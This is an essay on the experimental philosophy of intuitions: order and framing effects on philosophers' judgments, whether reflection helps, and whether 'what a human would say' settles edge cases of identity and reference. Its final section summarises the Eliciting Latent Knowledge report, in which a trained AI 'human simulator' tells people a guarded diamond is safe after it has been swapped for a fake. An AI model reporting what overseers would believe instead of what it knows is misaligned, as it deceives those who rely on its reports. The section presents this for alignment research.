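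Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), then tested philosophers under conditions meant to help them do better. 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects read about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one story, someone flips a switch that sends the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In another, someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In a third, someone uses a lever to drop a person onto the track. Each participant rated the switch and one of the other two actions on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

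People who read about flipping the switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, while those who had just read about the push or the drop gave it 4.2 (d = 0.62). Order had less effect on ratings of the push and the drop (d = 0.18 and 0.31). The researchers found no reliable difference between philosophers and others in the size of these effects, although the study had a 95 percent chance of detecting even a small difference.

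People who read about pushing the hiker first judged the switch more harshly, but people who read about the switch first were hardly more lenient about the push. The first group could be defended as wanting to be consistent, since after condemning the push they might have seen no important difference between the two actions, but the second group could have reasoned the same way. Even after both groups had read the same two stories, 45 percent of those who started with the push rated the two actions the same, compared with 24 percent of those who started with the switch.

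The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first story, compared with 49 for the others. They were also less likely to rate the two actions the same (39 percent did, compared with 54 percent of the others). But the researchers found no sign that reflection reduced the effect of order, so thinking longer seems to have changed people's answers without making them more stable.

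Specializing in ethics didn't make philosophers less sensitive to the order of the cases either. Among philosophy professors who specialized in it, 26 percent rated the two actions the same when they read about the switch first, and 56 percent did when they read about it second. Among the other philosophers, 42 and 52 percent did. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance (p = .06), especially as the researchers compared many subgroups, but the expertise defence predicts that specialists would shift less.

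Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One response would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would be saved under each option, and others read how many would die. Among philosophers, 79 percent preferred the gamble when they read about deaths, but 32 percent did when they read about people saved. For non-philosophers, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. So at least 47 percent of the philosophers would have answered the two versions differently.

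The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that this may not be a mistake. If "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be, and "600 will die" means that at least 600 will, the certain option is better in the first version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then have read the sentences the same way in the second problem, which used the opposite wording. But participants' answers to the second problem were closer to an even split. Philosophers who regarded themselves as experts on framing effects presumably knew that the numbers were supposed to be exact, and the effect was no smaller among them.

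### A shark and five swimmers

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2021) tested a wider range of influences and found results more favourable to philosophers. In their preregistered experiment, moral philosophers and laypeople read five stories, each with a different kind of framing. In one, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated a version that ended by mentioning the fisherman's death instead.

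This change of wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. In a story like the one about the disease, framing affected both groups. Across all five stories, framing significantly affected both philosophers and laypeople, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the groups.

A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, since the two effects may be nearly the same size. Wiegmann and Horvath do report in their journal article about the experiment, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (2020), that philosophers were less biased than laypeople in the shark and disease stories. Wiegmann later said in reply to Schwitzgebel that only the difference for the disease story (p = .006) would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. With five tests, the usual correction multiplies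 each p value by five, which raises the disease story's to .03.

Wiegmann and Horvath found that the wording of the disease story influenced philosophers less than laypeople, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman found philosophers at least as influenced as other academics. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the difference came from chance, the materials or the participants. His comparison group also had graduate degrees, which may explain it. If higher education in general makes people somewhat less susceptible to wording, philosophers could do better than the public without doing better than chemists or historians.

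Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment also casts doubt on the finding that students' and philosophers' answers shift in opposite directions when a story is about "you" instead of Jim. They found no significant effect of point of view in either group and think there probably isn't one. This weakens one piece of evidence against the expertise defence, but other evidence remains. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found that even free will experts' answers varied with their personalities.

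Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, but that nobody can identify those cases by reflection alone. A philosopher who wants to rely on the expertise defence for a story about boats would need experiments on similar stories.

### Philosophers and the teleporter

Even if philosophers' answers were stable, they could settle an edge case only if philosophers largely agreed about it. The teleporter is a good test because most philosophers know the story. *Survey Results* reports how 1,785 philosophers answered a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. One question read, in full, "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?"

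Of the 1,575 who answered it, 35 percent accepted or leaned towards survival, 40 percent accepted or leaned towards death, and the rest gave some other response. When PhilPapers asked 931 philosophers the same question in 2009, 36 percent favoured survival and 31 percent favoured death, according to *Who Are You?* (Carroll, 2009). The two surveys covered different groups of philosophers, so we can't conclude that opinion has moved towards death. But neither answer had a majority in either year.

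These figures limit how reliable philosophers' judgments about this case can be. If the correct answer is either survival or death, at least 60 percent of the philosophers in the 2020 survey didn't give it. If the correct answer is that there is no fact of the matter, about three quarters didn't give it. The same argument applies to any group of experts who split over a case, even when we don't know which answer is correct.

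Philosophers could agree on a theory of personal identity and still disagree about the teleporter. In the same survey, 44 percent, or about 705 people, accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, but only about 555 favoured survival. So at least 150 of those with a psychological view did not say that the traveller survives. They may still be consistent, because some psychological theories require memories to continue through the right kind of cause, such as a working brain. Philosophers agreed more about replacing the brain with a digital copy, which 54 percent considered death and 27 percent considered survival, but even that majority is well short of four in five.

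Ordinary people agreed more about Derek's trip to Venus than philosophers did about the teleporter. This may be because the ordinary people had read a story about a journey, and answers about copies depend heavily on the story. The philosophers read no story, so each could have had a different version in mind. They also came from every area of philosophy, and specialists in personal identity might agree more. But if the specialists agreed because they all applied the same theory, their shared answer would be only as well supported as that theory.

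### Thinking it over

The reflection defence would be useful even if philosophers had no special skill, because researchers could ask people to think harder. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried this in *On Second Thought*, using four cases on which they say philosophers mostly agree and laypeople often don't.

| Case | Participants | What most philosophers think |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that stopped days ago | 179, then another 264 | She doesn't know the time |
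| Kate gives the right date in an exam after studying it, but without much conviction | 385 | If she knows the date, she must also believe it |
| The head of a film studio doesn't care that a policy will make its films better, or worse | 701 | Whether he knows this doesn't depend on which it is |
| John has heard only that Gödel proved a theorem, which Gödel in fact took from someone else | 274 | John's word "Gödel" refers to the man who took it |

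Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering. Others expected double pay for the right answer (all of them were paid double), expected to have to explain their answer, or solved a mathematical puzzle first to get them thinking analytically. A control group just read the story and answered. Everyone also filled in a questionnaire about whether they preferred careful analysis or intuition.

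Almost nothing detectably changed people's answers. In the experiment about Kate, more than 80 percent of the control group said that she knew the date, but only about 30 percent of those asked about belief said that she believed it. None of the four methods reliably reduced this gap. People who chose to take longer gave much the same answers as people who answered quickly. People who preferred careful analysis also answered, on average, much like everyone else.

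The only clear exception was in the second experiment about Wanda, where people who expected extra pay were more likely than the control group to say that she knew the time (p = .004), which moved them further from the philosophers' answer. Kneer and colleagues also count the people who expected to give reasons as an exception, but that group's answers did not differ reliably from the control group's (p = .15). In the first experiment, both methods had seemed to bring people closer to the philosophers, so chance may explain much of this.

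Some of these experiments are weak evidence on their own that reflection has no effect. The first had only about 36 people in each condition. If one method had raised the share of people who agreed with philosophers from 40 to 60 percent, a direct comparison with the control group would have had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting it. But a large effect would probably have appeared in at least one of the five experiments, which had over 1,800 people in total. The reflection defence depends on a fairly large effect, because the gap between laypeople and philosophers is often large.

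Kneer and colleagues think that reflection usually leads people to find reasons for what they already believe. People do change their minds when they notice a mistake by their own standards, as in an arithmetic puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. If they see nothing wrong with their first judgment, more time just helps them defend it better. This would explain why reflection seldom changes a confident answer, but not why so many of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants changed their ratings of the switch and hiker cases. Perhaps the instructions to consider other versions of the story had more effect than a delay alone.

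Defenders of reflection can object that they meant something more thorough than a minute alone with a survey. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen thinks that we find out what people really judge only by talking with them, varying the examples and drawing out the implications. Kneer and colleagues admit that they haven't tested this. They reply that philosophers don't usually work this way either, since they judge each case first and compare their judgments later. They also warn against defining reflection so that it excludes bias, which would make the defence true by definition.

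Their description of philosophers doesn't fit Williams, who built a series of six cases to find out whether his first reaction would last. But his example doesn't help the reflection defence much, because after working through them he still didn't know which option A should choose. The people who gave the most reflective answers about John's rowboat were more evenly divided than the rest, so careful thought may sometimes reveal a conflict that people miss when they answer quickly.

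### What a chemist knows and what a philosopher practises

"Expert" can mean someone who knows the subject matter or someone practiced in thought experiments. A chemist knows what is in a liquid, while a philosopher discussing Twin Earth may know no more chemistry than anyone else but has practice in accepting the facts of a strange story, ignoring irrelevant details and noticing when a question has two meanings.

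A geneticist can find out which properties a strange animal has. But another genetic test won't help someone who knows all the facts and is still unsure whether parentage or genes make it a raccoon. In the earlier formula for confidence, that person needs a reason to change the w's, not the p's. Philosophers would have to provide that reason, and a steady reaction to thought experiments is not enough by itself.

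The two kinds of expert also learn in different ways. A chemist who misidentifies a liquid can find out from the next test, but no such test exists for a philosopher's judgment about XYZ. Horvath and Wiegmann did not find the stark differences between philosophers and laypeople that we would expect between experts and laypeople in chess or mathematics, where mistakes come to light. Philosophers do have some relevant skill. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did better than others on short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, although those problems have right answers that anyone can check.

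Some of the skill in reading thought experiments may also be easy to teach. If Koch and Wiegmann's practice questions helped people understand the story about Mary on Twin Earth, a short lesson can teach some of what, according to the expertise defence, takes years of training. But the questions may only have taught people which answer to expect, in which case a philosophy degree might do the same.

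### Correction or a different concept

When experts and laypeople disagree, the laypeople aren't always mistaken. A cook can accept everything a botanist says about why a cucumber's seeds and flowers make it a fruit, and still group it with the vegetables without being wrong, because the botanist has only described another way to classify plants. By contrast, a buyer who calls a ring gold will normally retract the claim on learning from a jeweller that it is brass, because the jeweller has corrected an error.

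One way to test this is to explain the expert's reason to laypeople and see whether they change their answer. If they withdraw it once they understand the reason, the expert has corrected them by their own standards. If they understand the reason and keep their answer, they may be using a different concept or weighing the same considerations differently. For example, the Italian chemists, who were stricter than laypeople about what is "only partly water", could explain to them what else is in pond water. A study could then measure how many laypeople adopted the stricter standard, and whether they kept to it when they next talked about a pond.

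The same test could be used on philosophers' agreement about Wanda and the stopped clock. Philosophy students are taught that people in cases like hers lack knowledge because they are right only by luck. Kneer and colleagues gave people time and money but did not tell them this reason. If laypeople heard it and still said that Wanda knows the time, philosophers might have trained one another to use "know" more strictly than other people do. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study by Machery in which experts' judgments about reference varied with their area of research. Training may shape people's judgments, or people may choose areas in which their judgments are popular.

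Most of this research is about what someone should do or knows, so it only partly applies to classification. People probably prefer a gamble when a question mentions deaths because of how they feel about losses, and deciding whether an animal is a skunk involves no losses. Order effects are more likely to carry over, since a person can compare any unclear case with the one before it. The Gödel case is closer to classification because it concerns what a word refers to, and reflection made no detectable difference in that case. In the experiments with genetically altered salmon, graduate students' answers depended on the context about as much as other people's did, but the students came from many subjects and were not specialists in fish or philosophy.

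A direct test would be to tell philosophers who work on identity that John's friends want to borrow Drifter, for an outing in one version and for a museum in the other. If their training protects them from irrelevant details, the purpose of the loan should affect their answers less than it seems to affect other people's. But they might say the purpose is relevant because it determines what "Drifter" means in that conversation. The researchers would then have to decide whether the philosophers had resisted a bias or found a justification for it.

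## Whether "what a human would say" settles an edge case

Suppose John dies and leaves his boat Drifter to Suzy and all his other property to Andy. His executor has two boats that might be Drifter and can give Suzy only one. People disagree about which one is Drifter, and the same person may answer differently after learning more or thinking longer. So if the executor asks what a human would say, she still has to decide whose answer counts and what that person should know before giving it.

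"What a human would say" can mean at least four things. The *majority answer* is what most people who know the word say now. The *informed answer* is what one speaker would say after learning every relevant fact and thinking it over for as long as necessary. The *expert answer* comes from the specialists other speakers defer to. The *answer by sense* gives a separate answer for each sense of the word.

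The majority answer is the easiest to find out, but letting it settle an edge case makes the meaning of a word depend too much on what people happen to know. Cohnitz and Haukioja's *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts* quotes a passage in which Putnam imagines pieces of metal that nobody in Archimedes' day could have distinguished from gold, although we can do so easily. An ancient Greek would have called them gold. Putnam thinks the Greek would have been mistaken, which would be impossible if the majority answer were always right. The majority answer can also change from one survey to the next, as it did when students classified animals that had come to look like another species.

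The informed answer handles the gold case better, since a Greek who learned what modern tests reveal might well take back the word. Philosophers have also defended this answer more carefully than any other.

### From all the facts to a verdict

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that people can apply a concept to a new case without having a definition of it. In their example, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and well supported, but Chalmers and Jackson think we can tell that he doesn't know it. Philosophers have tried for decades to agree on a definition of knowledge and failed, so we probably don't get this answer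 from a definition.

An argument for the informed answer can start from their account:

1. If people have a concept and reason well, enough information about the world lets them work out what the concept applies to. The information need not contain the word itself. A description of how H2O looks, behaves and fills the rivers is enough to work out that water is H2O.
2. They can do the same for ways the world might turn out to be. If they learned that XYZ filled our rivers, they would conclude that water is XYZ.
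3. Let E be a description that contains all the facts that matter. Accepting "if E, then this is water" then takes no further observation, only the concept and some reasoning.
4. Statements of this form therefore show how what a word applies to depends on the facts.
5. A complete description of an edge case is just another E, so whatever an informed and rational speaker would conclude about the case is correct.

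Chalmers and Jackson defend the first four steps for many or most concepts, but not the fifth. They acknowledge in a note that some concepts may "lose determinate application" in situations very different from what we take the actual world to be like. The fifth step also needs a reason to think the speaker's conclusion makes the answer correct. Michael Johnson and Jennifer Nado provide one, as Cohnitz and Haukioja describe it. Johnson and Nado's theory is that a word means a certain thing because the speaker would apply it to that thing if they had all the relevant information.

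For Twin Earth, the relevant information includes where the speaker lives. Someone could know everything about a universe with an H2O planet and an XYZ planet and still not know what water is, because they don't know which planet is theirs. Chalmers and Jackson therefore add a "you are here" marker to the description. As *A critique of Chalmers and Jackson's account of concepts* explains, "water" refers to XYZ if the watery liquid around us turns out to be XYZ. But if that liquid is H2O, the word refers to H2O in every other possible world too. So the second step doesn't conflict with Putnam's claim that the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water.

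Chalmers and Jackson set aside people who defer to others, but one of their examples shows how the informed answer can include the expert answer. The astronomer Leverrier uses "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus. His wife knows only that Neptune is something he is looking for. She could also work out what the name refers to, but only if she knew what he means by it.

Another of Jackson's arguments, which *Empirical metaphysics* (2008) calls his most powerful, is that philosophers can justify relying on intuitions about cases only if we know, without further observation, what determines when many of our words apply. *Empirical metaphysics* offers a different explanation of the intuitions, which allows them to be worth relying on even if we lack that knowledge. If this is right, someone could judge ordinary raccoons well without having a concept that covers every altered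 raccoon.

### Informed people who still disagree

The argument assumes that people with all the facts would reach a verdict. But in several studies of natural kind terms that Cohnitz and Haukioja review, the same people applied the terms sometimes by deep structure and sometimes by description. Some even accepted pairs of sentences that seemed to contradict each other.

Cohnitz and Haukioja reply that first reactions can be mistakes. One of them remembers hearing about Twin Earth as a first-year student and saying that XYZ was water. He soon felt that this was an error and wanted to take it back. If he had been surveyed before then, his answer would have counted against the view he now holds. They suggest that we can recognize a mistake by whether the speaker would withdraw it. Someone who calls a married man a bachelor has made a slip if they retract it when challenged, but is using the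 word differently if they insist on it after careful thought.

This is a sensible test, but the anecdote is weak evidence about XYZ. The student may have changed his mind because of an older student's comment, so he may have been learning what philosophers usually say. The test also works only if one answer survives reflection. Williams was still drawn to two answers after working through his six cases, and a fully informed person might likewise remain undecided.

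Two informed people could also be certain of different answers. Chalmers and Jackson imagine a city-dweller who uses "water" for what comes out of taps and a beach-dweller who uses it for what is in the sea, and they accept that the two would apply the word by different rules. The difference matters little while taps and oceans contain the same liquid. But if Suzy and Andy would go on disagreeing about Drifter however much they learned, the executor can't decide which boat to hand over by asking what an informed person would say.

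It is also unclear which facts are relevant. Johnson and Nado count any fact that would influence the speaker's use of the word. By that standard, the friends' plan to take Drifter to a museum may be relevant to which boat it is, since people seem to answer differently when they hear about the plan. To exclude the plan as a distraction, we would need a different standard of relevance.

People also have to learn the facts in some order. Suppose two people are told about the raccoon's offspring with a skunk's genes. Mia first hears about the parents, decides that parentage makes an animal what it is, and later treats the new genes as a medical curiosity. Leo first hears about the genes and later treats the parents as a detail of the animal's history. They end up knowing the same things and disagreeing. If V(o) is a person's final verdict after learning the facts in order o, that person has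 a single informed answer only if

V(o₁) = V(o₂) for any two orders o₁ and o₂.

The order of the stories affected people's final judgments about the runaway boxcar, though nobody seems to have tested this for animals or boats. A defender of the informed answer could reply that ideal reasoners would reconsider the facts in every order. That would help if they then settled on one verdict, but they might discover that they could have reached either verdict.

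### Features that never came apart

The philosophers Kathleen Wilkes (1988) and Edouard Machery (2017) raised a more basic doubt about judgments of strange cases. People learned to use words in a world where the relevant features occurred together, so they may not have learned how to apply those words when the features occur separately.

People could apply the word "raccoon" by parentage, by genes, or by looks and behaviour. If every animal that people have ever called a raccoon satisfied all three rules, a lifetime of correct use fits each rule equally well. When someone says that the animal with replaced genes is a skunk, they may be following a rule they have always followed or one they have just adopted.

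Cohnitz and Haukioja describe a way to tell whether someone who starts using a word as experts do was deferring to the experts all along or has changed what they mean by the word. Earlier uses that conflict with the experts' were mistakes if the person was deferring, but may have been correct if the meaning changed. This doesn't help with the altered raccoon, because the three rules agree about every animal the person has met before, so no rule they choose now would require them to correct an earlier use.

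An unfamiliar case can still have a settled answer. Few people have seen a raccoon with a bleached stripe, but older children can confidently say what it is. The objection is more convincing when people who know all the facts still disagree, or when irrelevant details change their answers. Chalmers and Jackson allow for such cases in their note, but they don't say how strange a situation has to be before a concept stops applying clearly.

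Some words may lack a single rule even in ordinary use. The philosopher Mark Wilson criticizes the idea that a word is attached to one property. In *Platforms Patchworks and Parking Garages*, Brandom says he thinks Wilson has a great deal of evidence that this picture doesn't fit how concepts actually work. If Wilson is right, we shouldn't assume that "raccoon" has one rule we could discover by asking the right questions.

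### Could the world decide instead?

Some philosophers think that facts outside speakers determine what a word refers to, whatever the speakers would say. David Lewis argued that words tend to refer to the more natural of the properties that fit their use, those that best match the real divisions in nature. On this view, XYZ could fail to be water even if every informed person called it water. A survey that split 60 to 40 would not matter much, since one group could be wrong.

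Cohnitz and Haukioja agree that a liquid's composition may determine whether it is water, but they think this is only because of how speakers are disposed to use the word. If scientists found that almost all bachelors and a few married women shared an unusual brain structure, we wouldn't start calling the women bachelors. But if scientists found that almost all the metal we call gold had the same atomic number as a greenish metal, Cohnitz and Haukioja think we would accept the greenish metal as gold. The two words work differently because we let such discoveries change how we apply "gold" but not "bachelor."

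One argument against Lewis uses an imagined community in which everyone uses and corrects a word as if it referred to things with a certain function. Suppose the word is "pencil" and the function is writing, so people who ask for pencils get something to write with. If some outside fact made the word refer to a natural kind instead, that fact would explain nothing about how these people understand one another. This is a good objection if the point of a theory of reference is to explain communication. But someone who thinks reference is about truth could accept that the community communicates well while saying false things about pencils.

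Cohnitz and Haukioja recommend studying how people revise their answers after learning new facts, hearing from experts and thinking further, to find out what speakers accept as a reason to correct themselves. In a 2009 study by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja, participants classified new samples and then learned that what they had read about the samples' underlying nature was wrong. Most changed their answers, which suggests that underlying nature matters to them. But the responses were still divided, and Cohnitz and Haukioja call the results inconclusive.

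That study used invented kinds because a pilot with familiar ones had gone badly. When told that scientists had found XYZ instead of H2O in the lakes and rivers, many participants assumed the scientists had lost their minds. They accepted the story once the researchers asked them to. But with an invented word, it is hard to tell whether people are correcting a mistake or still deciding what the word means. Cohnitz and Haukioja would prefer to observe how people use familiar words, but admit they find it difficult even to sketch a suitable experiment.

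Lewis's view would help most with water and least with Drifter. Neither a boat's repair history nor the history of its planks is obviously the more natural basis for identity, so naturalness may not settle which boat is Drifter.

### Three cases compared

The table applies the four kinds of answer to the dyed raccoon, the liquid on Twin Earth, and Drifter. Some entries are predictions, since nobody has surveyed zoologists about the raccoon or chemists about XYZ.

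| | Majority answer | Informed answer | Expert answer | Answer by sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyed raccoon | Probably a raccoon | A raccoon | A raccoon | A raccoon by birth and insides, a skunk only in looks |
| Liquid on Twin Earth | Depends on the question | Not water, if composition outweighs appearance on reflection | Not water, at least in chemistry | Water in an everyday sense, not in a chemical one |
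| Drifter | The repaired boat for an outing, no majority for a museum | May differ from person to person | No obvious experts | The repaired boat as the one in continuous use, the other as the original wood |

All four answers lead to "raccoon", unless looking like a skunk is enough to make an animal literally a skunk, so it makes little difference which we choose. The choice would matter if the doctors had also replaced the animal's genes, because biologists might disagree about whether genes or parentage were more important.

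The majority answer about the liquid depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Most people denied that Mary's pond contained water, but far fewer simply answered "no" about a similar liquid when they could also say that it was water in one sense but not in another. Experts give a clearer answer, but chemists could give it only after they knew what water was made of. The two-senses answer fits the mixed responses well if "water" has two senses, which researchers still dispute.

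The answers differ most about Drifter, even though everyone already knows what happened to every plank, so more information about the boats is unlikely to help. The answer by sense is accurate but doesn't settle which boat the executor should give Suzy. The executor could look for evidence of what John wanted, such as a letter about the boat he took out every summer. If she finds none, she will have to make a decision about the will that a survey of how people use the name can't settle.

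### Asking an AI system about a diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI system to report what it knows in terms that people understand. They imagine a system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. The system may represent the room as a list of what is at each position, so to answer "Is the diamond still in the room?" it has to translate this into human concepts. One possible result of training, the "direct translator", does this. Another, the "human simulator", works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake, the human simulator will say that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues therefore want something closer to an informed answer, based on what the system knows, rather than the answer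 an uninformed human would give.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" deliberately sets aside questions whose answer is unclear even to someone who understands what happened. A thief who quickly swaps a diamond for a fake is a central example of robbery, but one who replaces its atoms one by one over many years is not. The paper says that research on this problem should mostly ignore such borderline cases and look for answers that are unambiguously wrong. It says that whether the ship of Theseus is the same ship matters little for its purposes, and that the system should distinguish the possible reasons why the ship still *looks* the same. If someone secretly replaces a chair piece by piece, it may be unclear whether it is the same chair, but it would be plainly false to say that nothing has happened to it.

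Christiano and colleagues think that clear cases may be enough for safety. They argue that if it becomes ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and that people who are safe can leave harder questions to their future selves. Where all four kinds of answer agree, this avoids having to choose between them. But someone still has to recognize which cases are clear, and confidence alone is a poor guide, since people on both sides of the disagreement about Drifter were fairly sure they were right.
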